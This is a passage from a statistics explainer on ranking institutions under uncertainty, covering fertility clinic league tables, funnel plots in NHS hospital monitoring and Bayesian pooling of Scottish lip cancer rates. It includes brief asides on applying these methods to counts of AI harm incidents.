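3. Rank the three drawn rates and write down each clinic's position.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count how often each clinic took each position.

The table shows three of the runs.

| Run | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C | Order, lowest first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.69% | 6.36% | 7.85% | A, B, C |
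| 2 | 4.01% | 5.71% | 5.00% | A, C, B |
| 10,000 | 3.82% | 3.84% | 5.46% | A, B, C |

Clinic A came lowest in 74% of runs, B came in the middle in 55%, and C came highest in 70%. A league table would rank C first, although there is a 30% chance that one of the others is better.

Each of the 52 clinics has 10,000 simulated ranks. When a clinic's ranks are sorted from lowest to highest, the 250th and the 9,750th mark the ends of its 95% rank interval, the range of positions it could plausibly hold.

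All 18 unusual clinics could be placed confidently in the correct half of the table. Five could be placed confidently in the top quarter, but only one, King's College Hospital in London, in the bottom quarter. King's had the most treatments of any clinic, 1,453, and a rate of 8.6%. Its roughly 125 births were enough to estimate its true rate at about 7% to 10%. Several clinics had lower rates than King's, including Withington Hospital, which came last with 4.9%. But Withington had started only 147 treatments, so its rank interval extended beyond the bottom quarter.

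Southmead General Hospital ranked sixth from the top, with a rate of 21.5%. It had started only 82 treatments, with about 18 births, so its true rate could have been anything from about 14% to 32%. Marshall and Spiegelhalter could not confidently place it even in the top half. The smallest clinic, Newham General, had 68 treatments and ranked near the middle. In a commentary printed with the paper, Colin Sanderson and Martin McKee point out that Newham's true rank could have been anywhere between third from the bottom and third from the top.

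### Why ranks are noisier than rates

A large clinic can have a fairly certain rate and still have a very uncertain rank. Bourne Hall had 1,315 treatments, second only to King's, and a rate of 14.1%, which puts its true rate between about 12% and 16%. But 20 of the 52 clinics, including Bourne Hall, had observed rates in that range. Its rank interval ran from 15th to 36th from the bottom, which covers 22 of the 52 positions. A clinic's rank depends on chance variation in the results of clinics with similar rates as well as its own, and in the crowded middle of the table a small change in rate moves it past many others.

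The same crowding makes changes in rank hard to interpret. Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places when its rate fell by 4.2 percentage points from one year to the next, a change that was not statistically significant. St Mary's Hospital dropped ten places when its rate fell by 0.9 points. Of the 47 clinics with figures for both years, only five had significant changes in their rates, three for the worse and two for the better. The rankings still partly reflected real differences between clinics. The correlation between the two years' rankings was 0.65, and NURTURE in Nottingham, which rose 36 places, had really improved its rate, by 13.6 points.

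Even these rank intervals may be too narrow. Each simulated rate starts from the observed rate, which already includes a year's good or bad luck, so the clinics look further apart than they are. The problem is worst when the true rates are nearly equal. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, corrected a closely related method, which resamples the data, for this problem. In a ranking of schools, the correction made the intervals 58% longer on average.

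*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) compares institutions in pairs instead of simulating ranks. An institution's best possible rank is one more than the number of others that are demonstrably better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of institutions minus the number that are demonstrably worse. The test for a demonstrable difference has to be strict, because 52 clinics make 1,326 pairs and some will differ by chance. The strict test makes the intervals reliable when institutions are tied, but wider than necessary when they aren't.

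### Seventy-two births and one incident

The average clinic had 495 treatments and about 72 births, though statisticians often treat clinics like these as a small-numbers problem. Chance typically moves a count of 72 by about 12%, compared with 100% for a count with a mean of one. Newham, whose rank could have been almost anything, had about nine births. The table of harms to children has as many financial incidents, and four of its eleven categories have even fewer incidents.

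AI harm categories are easier to rank than clinics in one respect, because their counts differ much more than clinics' success rates do. The highest clinic rate was about five times the lowest, while the largest category of harm to children had 475 times as many incidents as the smallest. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method of pairs to counts that divide up a common total, such as votes for parties. The adapted method remains valid for categories with very small shares. In survey data from Greater Melbourne, it placed the Green Party exactly fourth, while resampling gave a range from third to seventh. In the seven least populous areas of Australia, there were too few respondents to say anything useful about the order.

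A test of this kind places the category with a single incident anywhere from seventh to eleventh among the eleven categories of harm to children. The 2026 OWASP analysis also gives rank intervals for AI security risks.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter also fitted a hierarchical model, which treats the clinics' true rates as draws from a shared distribution. They left out the results because pooling made little difference with so many treatments per clinic. A rough calculation from the published rates supports this for most clinics but not for the smallest. Pooling would move the estimated rate for a clinic with 500 treatments about a seventh of the way towards the average, but it would move Southmead's about halfway, from 21.5% to 18%.

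Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009), in *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, found a similar result for 13 Dutch clinics with between 41 and 453 pregnancies each. Pooling left the clinics' order unchanged. They estimated that true differences accounted for 90% of the variation between clinics, a share they call "rankability". For ten Dutch stroke centres with smaller numbers, rankability was 55%, below the 70% they suggest as a reasonable minimum for ranking.

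### Publishing without a single rank

There are still reasons to publish outcomes. Goldstein thought that public institutions should be accountable and that performance data help, as long as readers can see how uncertain the rankings are. Parents of children who had heart surgery at Bristol said they would never have agreed to it if they had known the death rate. Officials in Scotland decided to publish partly because they expected privately circulated figures to leak and cause scares.

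There is little evidence that publishing results improves care. A review described by Mason and Street found evaluations of only seven reporting systems, all American, and concluded that there might be a small benefit. Patients rarely used the figures, but hospitals sometimes did. One hospital traced its poor results to high-risk patients having emergency bypass operations, changed how it cared for them, and improved. Publication can also do harm. Bird and colleagues report that when New York published death rates for named heart surgeons, surgeons tended to avoid high-risk patients, and deaths rose among older patients who might have needed surgery.

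The simplest way to make a table less misleading is to print intervals and stop sorting by performance. Sanderson and McKee suggest ordering institutions by geography or type of patient instead. For readers curious about ranks, they suggest printing those of several recent years side by side, which would show how much the ranks vary from year to year.

Another option is to sort institutions into a few tiers, as the government did when it gave hospitals zero to three stars. This removes meaningless distinctions within a tier but makes the boundaries more important, and a hospital near a boundary can change tier by chance. Bird and colleagues therefore want tiers to be reported with a statement of uncertainty too.

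The probability that an institution is among the worst is more useful for deciding where to send inspectors. For a clinic, this is the share of the 10,000 simulation runs in which it lands in, say, the bottom quarter. A clinic with a 90% chance of being there deserves a closer look, even though its 95% rank interval extends beyond that quarter. Probabilities are also useful to people choosing between a few institutions. Goldstein describes a comparison of three Bristol schools in which the school most likely to be the best had only a 44% chance of being the best.

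Lingsma and colleagues prefer a single number, the expected rank, which averages over the positions a clinic might hold. The top Dutch clinic had an expected rank of 1.4 and the bottom one 11.9, while the clinics in fourth and fifth place were nearly tied at 5.0 and 5.1. But the expected rank doesn't distinguish an average clinic from one whose quality is unknown, because both can fall near the middle.

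The HFEA now tells patients that it is "extremely difficult" to compare clinics' success rates fairly, and its *Choose a clinic* page explains the "reliability range" it gives with each rate. These ranges are 99.8% intervals, according to the HFEA's *PRISM CaFC assumptions and methodology for CaFC success rates* (2025). If 52 clinics were all exactly average, 95% intervals would wrongly single out two or three a year, and 99.8% intervals about one every ten years. Spiegelhalter later proposed the funnel plot, which makes unusual institutions stand out without ranking the rest.

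## Funnel plots in British hospital monitoring

Spiegelhalter explained how funnel plots work in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2005). Each hospital is a dot, with its result, such as its death rate, on the vertical axis and the amount of data behind that result on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the standard, and curves above and below it show how far chance could plausibly move the result of a hospital that exactly meets the standard. The curves are far apart on the left, where hospitals are small and their results vary more by chance, and get closer towards the right.

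### What goes into the plot

The vertical axis shows the indicator, which for hospital deaths is usually the observed number divided by the expected number. A statistical model uses factors such as age and illness to estimate each patient's risk of dying, and the expected number is the sum of these risks. For example, if 100 patients each have a 10% risk, the expected number is ten, and if 17 of them die, the ratio is 1.7.

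The horizontal line is the target, often a ratio of 1, but a regulator can choose a different goal. The method treats the target as known exactly, which can be unfair if the target comes from a small count. In 2004 the government set out to halve MRSA, a drug-resistant bloodstream infection, and gave each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) yearly targets based on its own count for 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset had only 23 cases in that baseline year, down from 37 the year before. Over the next four years it had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases, and missed its target in three of them. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) says that this way of setting targets penalised trusts for one lucky year.

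The horizontal axis shows precision, measured by the number of patients for a simple proportion and by the expected number of deaths for a ratio.

The curved lines are the control limits, and most funnel plots have two pairs. A hospital that exactly meets the target should fall outside the 95% limits one time in 20 and outside the 99.8% limits one time in 500, with half of these results above the limits and half below. The two pairs lie about two and three standard deviations from the target. Unlike the intervals for the fertility clinics, which surround each clinic's own result, the limits surround the target, so an analyst can draw them before seeing any data.

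### A hospital with ten expected deaths

For a ratio of observed to expected deaths, Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculate exact limits from the Poisson distribution with mean E, the expected number of deaths. The upper and lower 95% limits use cumulative probabilities of 0.975 and 0.025, and the 99.8% limits use 0.999 and 0.001.

1. Find y, the smallest whole number for which P(Y ≤ y) is greater than p.
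2. Calculate y* = y − 0.5 + [p − P(Y < y)] / P(Y = y). If the answer is negative, use zero.
3. Divide y* by E to get the limit for the ratio.

Suppose a hospital has 10 expected deaths and 17 actual deaths. With a mean of 10, the chance of 16 or fewer deaths is 0.973 and the chance of 17 or fewer is 0.986, so y is 17 for the upper 95% limit. The chance of exactly 17 is 0.0128, so y* = 16.5 + (0.975 − 0.973)/0.0128, or about 16.7, and the limit for the ratio is 1.67. The hospital's ratio of 1.7 is just above the limit, and one fewer death would have put it inside. The upper 99.8% limit is 2.12, so it would take 22 deaths to cross it.

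The table gives the limits for hospitals of different sizes. The last two columns show how often a hospital with a true death rate twice the expected rate would exceed each upper limit.

| Expected deaths | 95% limits | 99.8% limits | Doubled rate above 95% limit | Doubled rate above 99.8% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 3.40 | 0 to 5.37 | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.21 to 1.98 | 0 to 2.65 | 54% | 14% |
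| 10 | 0.43 to 1.67 | 0.17 to 2.12 | 78% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.20 | 0.71 to 1.32 | over 99% | over 99% |

### When the expected count is tiny

Deaths come in whole numbers, so no limit can give a false-alarm rate of exactly 2.5% on each side. With ten expected deaths, the chance of more than 16 is 2.7% and the chance of more than 17 is 1.4%. *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (Manktelow and Seaton, 2012) compared three rules for setting the limits. The first keeps the chance of a false alarm below 2.5% on each side. The second, described above, comes closest to 2.5% on average. The third keeps the chance at 2.5% or above. For expected counts up to ten, the median chance of a false high alarm was 1.6% under the first rule, 2.3% under the second and 3.8% under the third, where it could reach 21%.

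The three rules never differ by more than one death, but that can change how many types of operation are flagged. In data on children's heart surgery in Oxford from 2000 to 2008, each type of operation had fewer than two expected deaths. The cautious and middle rules flagged one type of operation, while the eager rule flagged four. Manktelow and Seaton suggest that the eager rule may suit an outcome as serious as a child's death, while the cautious rule may suit an outcome such as minor infection. They advise choosing the rule before doing the analysis.

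Very good results are even harder to detect in small hospitals, because the number of deaths can't go below zero. A hospital that expects less than one death has at least a 37% chance of having none, so having none doesn't show that it is unusually safe. Under the recipe above, zero deaths count as unusually low only when the expected number is above 3.0 for the 95% limit, or above 6.2 for the 99.8% limit. The eager rule puts its lower limit above zero, but the resulting flag is worthless, because it would mark 99.9% of ordinary hospitals with 0.001 expected deaths as unusually good.

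The minimum sample size for a funnel plot depends on how large a difference the analyst needs to detect. For at least a 75% chance of detecting a doubled death rate, the analyst needs about 10 expected deaths with the 95% limit and about 20 with the 99.8% limit. The guidelines in Verburg (2018), *Intensive care unit benchmarking*, call for a separate check of sample size before drawing the plot. When Verburg applied the guidelines to Dutch intensive care data, a plot of deaths among all patients passed the checks. Plots for separate types of admission failed, some because each unit had too few patients and others because the ratio of observed to expected deaths still depended on how ill the patients were.

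Many funnel plots place the limits at equal distances above and below the target. This shortcut works badly for small counts because their distribution has a long upper tail. With five expected deaths, it puts the upper 99.8% limit at 11.9 deaths. An ordinary hospital would exceed that limit 0.5% of the time, about five times the intended 0.1%.

Averages of skewed scores have the same problem. Of 237 English providers of hip replacements, eight had average patient-reported results beyond the symmetric limit for poor performance, but only five were beyond a limit simulated from patients' actual scores. For providers with up to 150 operations, the symmetric limit produced false alarms at two to three times the intended rate.

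### Twenty hospitals or two hundred

The table shows how many hospitals to expect outside the limits if all are exactly on target, assuming they are independent and large enough for the limits to be accurate.

| Limits | False alarms among 20 hospitals | Chance of at least one | False alarms among 200 hospitals | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1 | 64% | 10 | over 99% |
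| 99.8% | 0.04 | 4% | 0.4 | 33% |

Half of these would be falsely good results. False results become more numerous as a regulator monitors more indicators. England's healthcare regulator tracked more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths, which would produce about 200 false high alarms even at the 99.8% limit.

As with the fertility clinics, the number expected by chance roughly indicates how many alarms are false. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the change in MRSA rates at 168 trusts between 2006–07 and 2007–08. Sixteen trusts were outside the 95% limits, compared with 8.4 expected by chance alone, so about half of the 16 may have been false alarms. Three were outside the 99.8% limits, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. The American company HealthGrades used 90% limits to give hospitals one star or five. By the same reasoning, Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimate that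 between a third and a half of the hospitals it rated as unusually good or bad were not unusual.

An analyst can also set the limits to directly control this share, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. A common procedure starts with each hospital's P-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if the hospital were on target. To keep the expected share of false alarms below 10% among 200 hospitals, the analyst sorts the P-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0005, the second with 0.001, and so on in steps of 0.0005. The analyst then investigates every hospital up to and including the last one whose P-value is below its threshold. This is less strict than trying to avoid every false alarm, which makes sense if being flagged only leads to a closer look at the records.

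### When half the hospitals look unusual

Sometimes far more hospitals are outside the limits than chance or a few bad hospitals could explain. The guide *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* gives the example of the length of patients' stays at 54 Arizona hospitals, 25 of which were outside the 99% limits. This is overdispersion, meaning more variation than the Poisson distribution predicts. The Poisson distribution was a poor fit for these data because the days of one patient's stay are not independent events. After a correction for overdispersion, nine hospitals were still outside the limits.

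Overdispersion can have several causes. The model of expected deaths may leave out something important about the patients, hospitals may follow different policies, or care may really be better in some places than in others. In very large hospitals, the limits are so narrow that even trivial differences cross them. Better data on patients would address the first cause, but analysts often have to work with the data they have and widen the limits instead.

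One way is to inflate the limits by a factor. The analyst first calculates how many standard errors each hospital is from the target:

z = (y − t) / s₀

Here y is the indicator, t is the target and s₀ is the standard error for a hospital that exactly meets the target. The average of the squared z-scores, φ, is about 1 if chance is the only source of variation. If φ is 4, the hospitals vary twice as much as they would by chance alone, so the analyst multiplies the distance from the target to each limit by √φ, which is 2.

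A truly bad hospital increases φ and so widens the limits used to judge it. Its corrected score, z/√φ, cannot exceed the square root of the number of hospitals. With nine hospitals the maximum is 3, which is below the 99.8% limit of 3.09, so no hospital could cross that limit however many of its patients died.

Analysts therefore reduce the influence of extreme hospitals before estimating φ. Winsorising replaces the highest 10% of z-scores with the 90th percentile and the lowest 10% with the 10th percentile. Trimming leaves the hospitals with those scores out of the estimate. With either method, analysts then compare every hospital's original result with the new limits.

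The other main correction assumes that even acceptable hospitals have slightly different true rates, with a standard deviation of τ. The limits become

t ± k · √(s₀² + τ²)

where k is 1.96 for the 95% limits and 3.09 for the 99.8% limits. The estimate of τ² comes from the variation left over after subtracting what chance would produce. With I hospitals and weights w = 1/s₀², it is

τ² = [Σz² − (I − 1)] / [Σw − Σw²/Σw]

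or zero if the result is negative. Under this correction, the limits stop narrowing once hospitals are large enough for s₀ to be negligible. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally prefer it because real funnels often stop narrowing too.

### Family doctors after Shipman

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 patients before his arrest in 1998. The public inquiry into the murders asked researchers at Imperial College London whether routine monitoring of death rates could catch such a doctor. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe their study of 1,009 general practitioners (GPs). Death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs, even after adjusting for patients' ages. The records contained little else about the patients, so the researchers had to allow for overdispersion.

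One study of GPs used a cumulative sum chart instead of a funnel plot. This chart adds up the evidence of excess deaths over time and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Ordinary variation between doctors causes the same difficulty with both methods. Between 1993 and 1999, the charts raised an alarm for twelve GPs, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

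Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, followed up five of the eleven GPs, all in West Sussex. In the year of the alarm, each had between 1.45 and 2.39 times as many patient deaths as expected for the age and sex of their patients. One had 50 deaths when about 21 were expected. On a funnel plot without a correction for overdispersion, all five would have been above the upper 95% limit and three above the 99.8% limit. GPs with a larger share of their patients' deaths in nursing homes tended to have a higher ratio of observed to expected deaths (correlation 0.95).

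Two experienced GPs reviewed the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care. But for 39 of the deaths, the notes held too little information for either reviewer to be confident about signing the death certificate. Billett and colleagues also point out that a nursing-home explanation does not show whether the care in those homes was good. The investigation was slow and costly, and at the pilot study's rate, monitoring all of the at least 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would require about 300 such investigations.

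Counting nursing-home residents separately when calculating expected deaths would have been a better fix than widening the limits, but the patient register didn't routinely record who lived in a home. Wider limits would have cleared some innocent doctors, but they would also have made it easier for a murderer to go unnoticed.

### How wider limits can hide a bad hospital

Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths after adult emergency admissions at 168 trusts in the third quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire, where a public inquiry later found appalling failures of care, was above the upper 99.8% limit when they allowed for overdispersion by adding a between-trust variance, but below it when they inflated the limits by a factor instead.

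The inflation doubled the width of the funnel, while the added variance had a standard deviation of 0.05 on the square-root scale used for the calculation. These figures give approximate upper 99.8% limits for trusts of two sizes:

| Expected deaths in the quarter | No correction | Inflated by a factor | With added variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.23 | 1.48 | 1.41 |
| 800 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.35 |

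The added variance is the more sensitive choice for the smaller trust but the less sensitive one for the larger. A trust with 800 expected deaths could have about 280 extra deaths in three months and still be inside the limits. Limits this wide are fair to hospitals if the variation comes from differences between patients that the model missed, but they make poor care look normal if it comes from differences in care.

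The choice of method also affects which hospitals are flagged in more recent data. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) applied an overdispersion-corrected funnel plot and two models in which hospitals' true rates vary to national heart audits. Among 41 hospitals doing heart surgery, the three methods together flagged three as unusual but agreed on only one. Among 88 hospitals that open blocked heart arteries without surgery, they flagged seven and agreed on two. The methods gave generally similar P-values, so much of the disagreement probably concerned hospitals close to a limit.

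### How English health bodies use funnel plots

Funnel plots are now a standard tool in the National Health Service (NHS). The University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* traces how they spread to audits of children's heart surgery, the register of joint replacements and comparisons of kidney transplants. The health department's guidance on outliers drew heavily on Spiegelhalter's work. The NHS used funnel plots extensively when it published results for individual surgeons in 2013. Pavlou and colleagues call detecting outliers an essential part of today's national audits, which cover conditions such as diabetes, dementia and lung cancer. A hospital outside the 95% limits is often called an "alert", and one outside the 99.8% limits an "alarm".

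The best-known use is the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, which the NHS has published for non-specialist hospital trusts since 2011. It compares observed with expected deaths, and its correction for overdispersion trims the extreme trusts instead of Winsorising them. The indicator has had two methods of setting limits. *Stafford Hospital*, an article in the magazine *Significance*, reports that they differ considerably in how many trusts they label as having high mortality. After the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, the NHS used the indicator to choose which hospitals to investigate further.

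Flagging a hospital can have serious consequences. Oxford stopped operating on children's hearts after a 2010 inquiry whose members included Spiegelhalter. In 2013, Leeds General Infirmary suspended the same kind of surgery amid concern about its death rate. Spiegelhalter and others then analysed revised data with funnel plots, and their analysis contributed to the decision to restart. Investigators should therefore check a flagged hospital's data for errors first, then look for differences between patients that the model missed, and only then suspect poor care.

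### Inside the limits

A hospital inside the funnel plot's limits may still be worse than average. For example, a hospital with ten expected deaths a year and a true death rate 30% above the standard will exceed the upper 95% limit in only about 16% of years. Combining ten years of data would raise the chance to about 80%.

In *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden differences in 877 yearly results from 88 Dutch intensive care units, covering about 760,000 admissions from 2013 to 2023. Only 12 results were outside the widened 99.8% limits, four of them on the high side, but the death rates of the other units differed by more than chance would explain. Even among the 671 results inside the narrower 95% limits, moving a patient between two randomly chosen units would typically change the odds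 of dying by a factor of 1.13. Some units were near the top of the funnel year after year without ever crossing the wider limit. Termorshuizen and colleagues recommend looking at trends over several years as well as each year's plot, but caution that even a persistently high ratio doesn't prove that care is poor.

English inspectors tested their own screening system, which combined z-scores from many indicators with trusts' statements about whether they met national standards. In 2006 they inspected the trusts that seemed most at risk and a random sample of the rest. They rejected 26% of the statements they checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random sample. The screening was useful for deciding where to inspect first, but it could not establish that the other trusts met the standards.

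A funnel plot also doesn't improve the estimate for any hospital. If a hospital has two deaths and only 0.5 expected, its dot stays at a ratio of 4. The dot is inside the limits because two or more deaths would happen 9% of the time by chance. But 4 is a poor guess at the true ratio when nearly all the other hospitals are close to 1, and pooling would produce a better one.

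## Lip cancer in Scottish districts: how hierarchical pooling works

Between 1975 and 1980, Scottish records show 536 cases of lip cancer in men, spread very unevenly over the country's 56 districts. One small district had nine cases where 1.4 would be expected for its population, and two districts had none. Clayton and Kaldor used these figures in *Empirical Bayes estimates of age-standardised relative risks for use in disease mapping* (1987), and statisticians have tested pooling methods on them since.

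*Conditional Autoregressive (CAR) models for disease mapping*, a worked example for the statistics program MultiBUGS, lists the observed and expected cases for every district. The expected number is roughly how many cases a district would have if its men got lip cancer as often as other Scottish men of their age. It replaces exposure here, so the direct estimate is the ratio of observed to expected cases, as in the hospital funnel plots. These ratios run from 0 to 6.4. Wakefield (2007), in *Disease mapping and spatial regression with count data*, notes that the expected numbers run from 1.1 to 88.7, and that many of the high ratios come from large, thinly populated northern districts.

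Chance alone can't explain the differences between districts. If every district's true ratio were 1, the squared differences between observed and expected cases, each divided by the expected cases, would add up to about 55 across the districts. The actual total is 486. But this total doesn't show how far to trust the small district's ratio, which is based on only nine cases.

### From a prior to a weighted average

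Suppose we know nothing about a district except that it is one of the 56. The spread of true ratios across all the districts is then a reasonable prior for this one. A convenient way to describe the spread is the gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with a long upper tail. For a true ratio λ, its height is proportional to

λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

The number a is the "shape" and b is the "rate", an unfortunate name that has nothing to do with rates of incidents. The mean is a/b, and the standard deviation is the mean divided by √a. A large a therefore describes units that are nearly alike. The update from prior to posterior takes three steps:

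1. If the true ratio is λ and the exposure is E, the count y follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. Leaving out factors that don't involve λ, the probability of y is λ^y · e^(−Eλ).
2. Multiplying this by the prior gives λ^(y+a−1) · e^(−(E+b)λ).
3. This has the same form as the prior, with y + a in place of a and E + b in place of b. The posterior is therefore also a gamma distribution, and its mean is

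(y + a) / (E + b)

The prior works like extra data, as if the district had already had a cases in b units of exposure. The same formula is also a weighted average of the direct estimate y/E and the prior mean a/b:

(y + a)/(E + b) = w · (y/E) + (1 − w) · (a/b), where w = E/(E + b)

The weight w on a district's own data depends on its exposure and on b, but not on how many cases it had. A district whose exposure equals b gets half its estimate from its own data and half from the other districts.

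### Nine cases, twenty-eight cases and none

For the Scottish districts, the best-fitting values are a = 1.88 and b = 1.32, so the shrinkage target is 1.88/1.32, or 1.42. The target is higher than the ratio for Scotland as a whole, which is 1, because it is an average over districts rather than over people, and the small districts tend to have high ratios.

District 1 in the dataset had nine cases and 1.4 expected. Its pooled estimate is (9 + 1.88)/(1.4 + 1.32) = 4.0, well below its direct estimate of 6.4. District 49, the largest, had 28 cases and 88.7 expected. Its pooled estimate is (28 + 1.88)/(88.7 + 1.32) = 0.33, close to its direct estimate of 0.32. The table shows three more districts.

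| District | Observed cases | Expected cases | Direct estimate | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 1.4 | 6.43 | 51% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 39 | 8.7 | 4.48 | 87% | 4.08 |
| 49 | 28 | 88.7 | 0.32 | 99% | 0.33 |
| 55 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 76% | 0.34 |
| 56 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 58% | 0.60 |

Pooling changes which districts rank highest and lowest. District 1 has the highest direct estimate, but District 2 has the highest pooled estimate because its 39 cases are much stronger evidence of a high rate than District 1's nine. The two pooled estimates are so close that District 1 is almost as likely to have the higher rate. District 49, which had 28 cases, has the lowest pooled estimate, even though two other districts had no cases.

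The pooled estimate is never zero, even when the count is, because a is always positive. Pooling also gives the two districts with no cases different estimates. Having no cases is fairly good evidence of a low rate in the district where 4.2 were expected, but weak evidence in District 56, where 1.8 were expected. District 56 therefore moves from joint last to 14th from the bottom, and its true ratio could plausibly be anything from about 0.05 to 1.7.

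Pooling moves estimates less when the units differ more. The Scottish districts differ a lot, with a standard deviation equal to 73% of the mean, so even District 1's observed rate still gets about half the weight in its estimate. If a and b were both 20, the standard deviation would be only 22% of the mean, and the same nine cases would give an estimate of 1.4. Wakefield warns that an outlying estimate based on little data will shrink even if it is right, so "we may miss an important excess". This happens with the heart-attack deaths discussed later, where the estimates shrink toward a badly chosen target.

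### Where a and b come from

In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates a and b from the same 56 counts, using a computer to find the values that make those counts most probable. Under the model, the counts have a negative binomial distribution, which is more spread out than the Poisson because the true ratios also vary.

*Mapping Disease and Mortality Rates Using Empirical Bayes Estimators* (Marshall, 1991) proposes a shortcut, which is to estimate the prior from simple averages, known as moments. As with the between-hospital variance τ² in the funnel plots, the real variation is what remains after subtracting chance, but here it determines the weights rather than the limits. The target is also different, because Marshall's estimator moves each rate towards the overall regional rate. For Scotland that rate is 1, and a and b are both about 1.25. District 56 then has a pooled estimate of 0.41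 instead of 0.60. Both methods are respectable, but their estimates for this district, which had no cases, differ by almost a third.

Empirical Bayes treats a and b as if they were known exactly, so its intervals are a little too narrow. Full Bayes puts priors on a and b and averages over their plausible values. With 56 districts this makes little difference. District 1's estimate rises from 4.0 to 4.1, and the upper end of its 95% interval rises from about 6.7 to 7.0. Wakefield found that the choice between empirical and full Bayes mattered less than the choice of target. The target can use known traits, such as the share of people who work outdoors (see the example of small American places).

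Estimates can also be pulled towards a local target. Marshall thought it hard to justify ignoring where districts are, and the MultiBUGS example pulls each district towards those it borders. By default it gives Orkney, Shetland and the Outer Hebrides no neighbours, so their estimates come entirely from the national baseline and the share of outdoor workers, and the cases recorded on the islands have no direct effect. AI harm categories have no borders, so an analyst who wants to pool similar ones has to decide which are similar.

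### Five or ten units instead of 56

Even with 56 districts, the full Bayes analysis puts the parameter a anywhere between about 1.1 and 2.7. With just a few units, the variation between them is much harder to estimate. The table understates this difficulty because it assumes that the analyst knows every unit's true rate exactly and that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell-shaped curve. The only uncertainty left is how well these few units represent the wider spread of rates.

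| Number of units | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 56 | 0.84 to 1.2 |

With five units, the top of the range is nearly five times the bottom. Small counts widen the range further, because the analyst also doesn't know the true rates.

This matters because the variation between categories determines the weights. Suppose AI harm categories average one incident per million conversations, and one category had four incidents in its first million. If the standard deviation between categories is half the mean, a and b are both 4 and the pooled estimate is 1.6 per million. If it is twice the mean, a and b are both 0.25 and the estimate is 3.4. Data on five categories could easily fit either standard deviation.

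The estimated variation between units can also be exactly zero, and then every unit gets the same pooled estimate, including one that is truly worse. When the real differences among five categories are as large as the chance variation in their direct estimates, the moment method still gives an estimate of zero about 26% of the time. With ten categories this happens about 12% of the time, and with 56 almost never.

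A full Bayes analysis avoids committing to zero variation, but when units are few, the prior on the variation strongly affects the result. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that a popular family of supposedly "noninformative" priors causes serious problems. When there are few units, he recommended the half-t family, which peaks at zero variation but has a long upper tail. In a 2018 post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, the preferred choice was the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This change in advice is a good reason to run the analysis under several priors and report how much the estimates differ.

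Wakefield suggests choosing the prior based on how much the true ratios could reasonably vary. For the lip-cancer data, the starting assumption was that 95% of districts would have ratios between half and twice the value predicted from outdoor work. Fitting the model to the data widened that range to between 0.35 and 2.96 times the prediction. Data from 56 districts were enough to correct the assumption, but data from only five often would not be.

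### What Stein's result guarantees

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein surprised many statisticians by showing that, for three or more means estimated at once, an estimator exists with a lower expected total squared error than the direct estimates, whatever the true means are. Squared error is the square of the distance between estimate and truth. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, explained the estimator as a form of empirical Bayes and applied it to baseball averages and disease rates.

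A common version moves each direct estimate yᵢ towards the average ȳ of all k estimates and needs at least four of them:

new estimate = ȳ + [1 − (k − 3)σ²/S] · (yᵢ − ȳ)

Here σ² is the chance variance of each direct estimate and S is the sum of the squared distances (yᵢ − ȳ)². The estimates move a long way toward ȳ when they are close together, because S is then small, and hardly move when they are far apart.

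The guarantee covers only the total error, so the error for an individual unit can rise. Suppose there are ten units, and each direct estimate has an expected squared error of 1 from chance, for a total of 10. Nine units have the same true mean, and the tenth has a true mean five standard errors higher. The formula above reduces the expected total to about 8.2. The expected error falls to about 0.66 for each of the nine similar units but rises to about 2.3 for the tenth.

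Stein's result holds even when the quantities are unrelated, so a fall in total error isn't evidence that the units are alike. Pooling very different units may barely reduce the error. The theorem assumes bell-shaped errors, so it is only a rough guide for counts of zero, one or two.

The more serious limitation for AI harms is that total squared error weights every unit equally. In the example, the tenth unit might be encouragement of self-harm and the other nine might be kinds of clerical mistake. If an analyst gave more weight to error in the self-harm estimate, pooling might make the weighted total worse.

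### Why both kinds of map mislead

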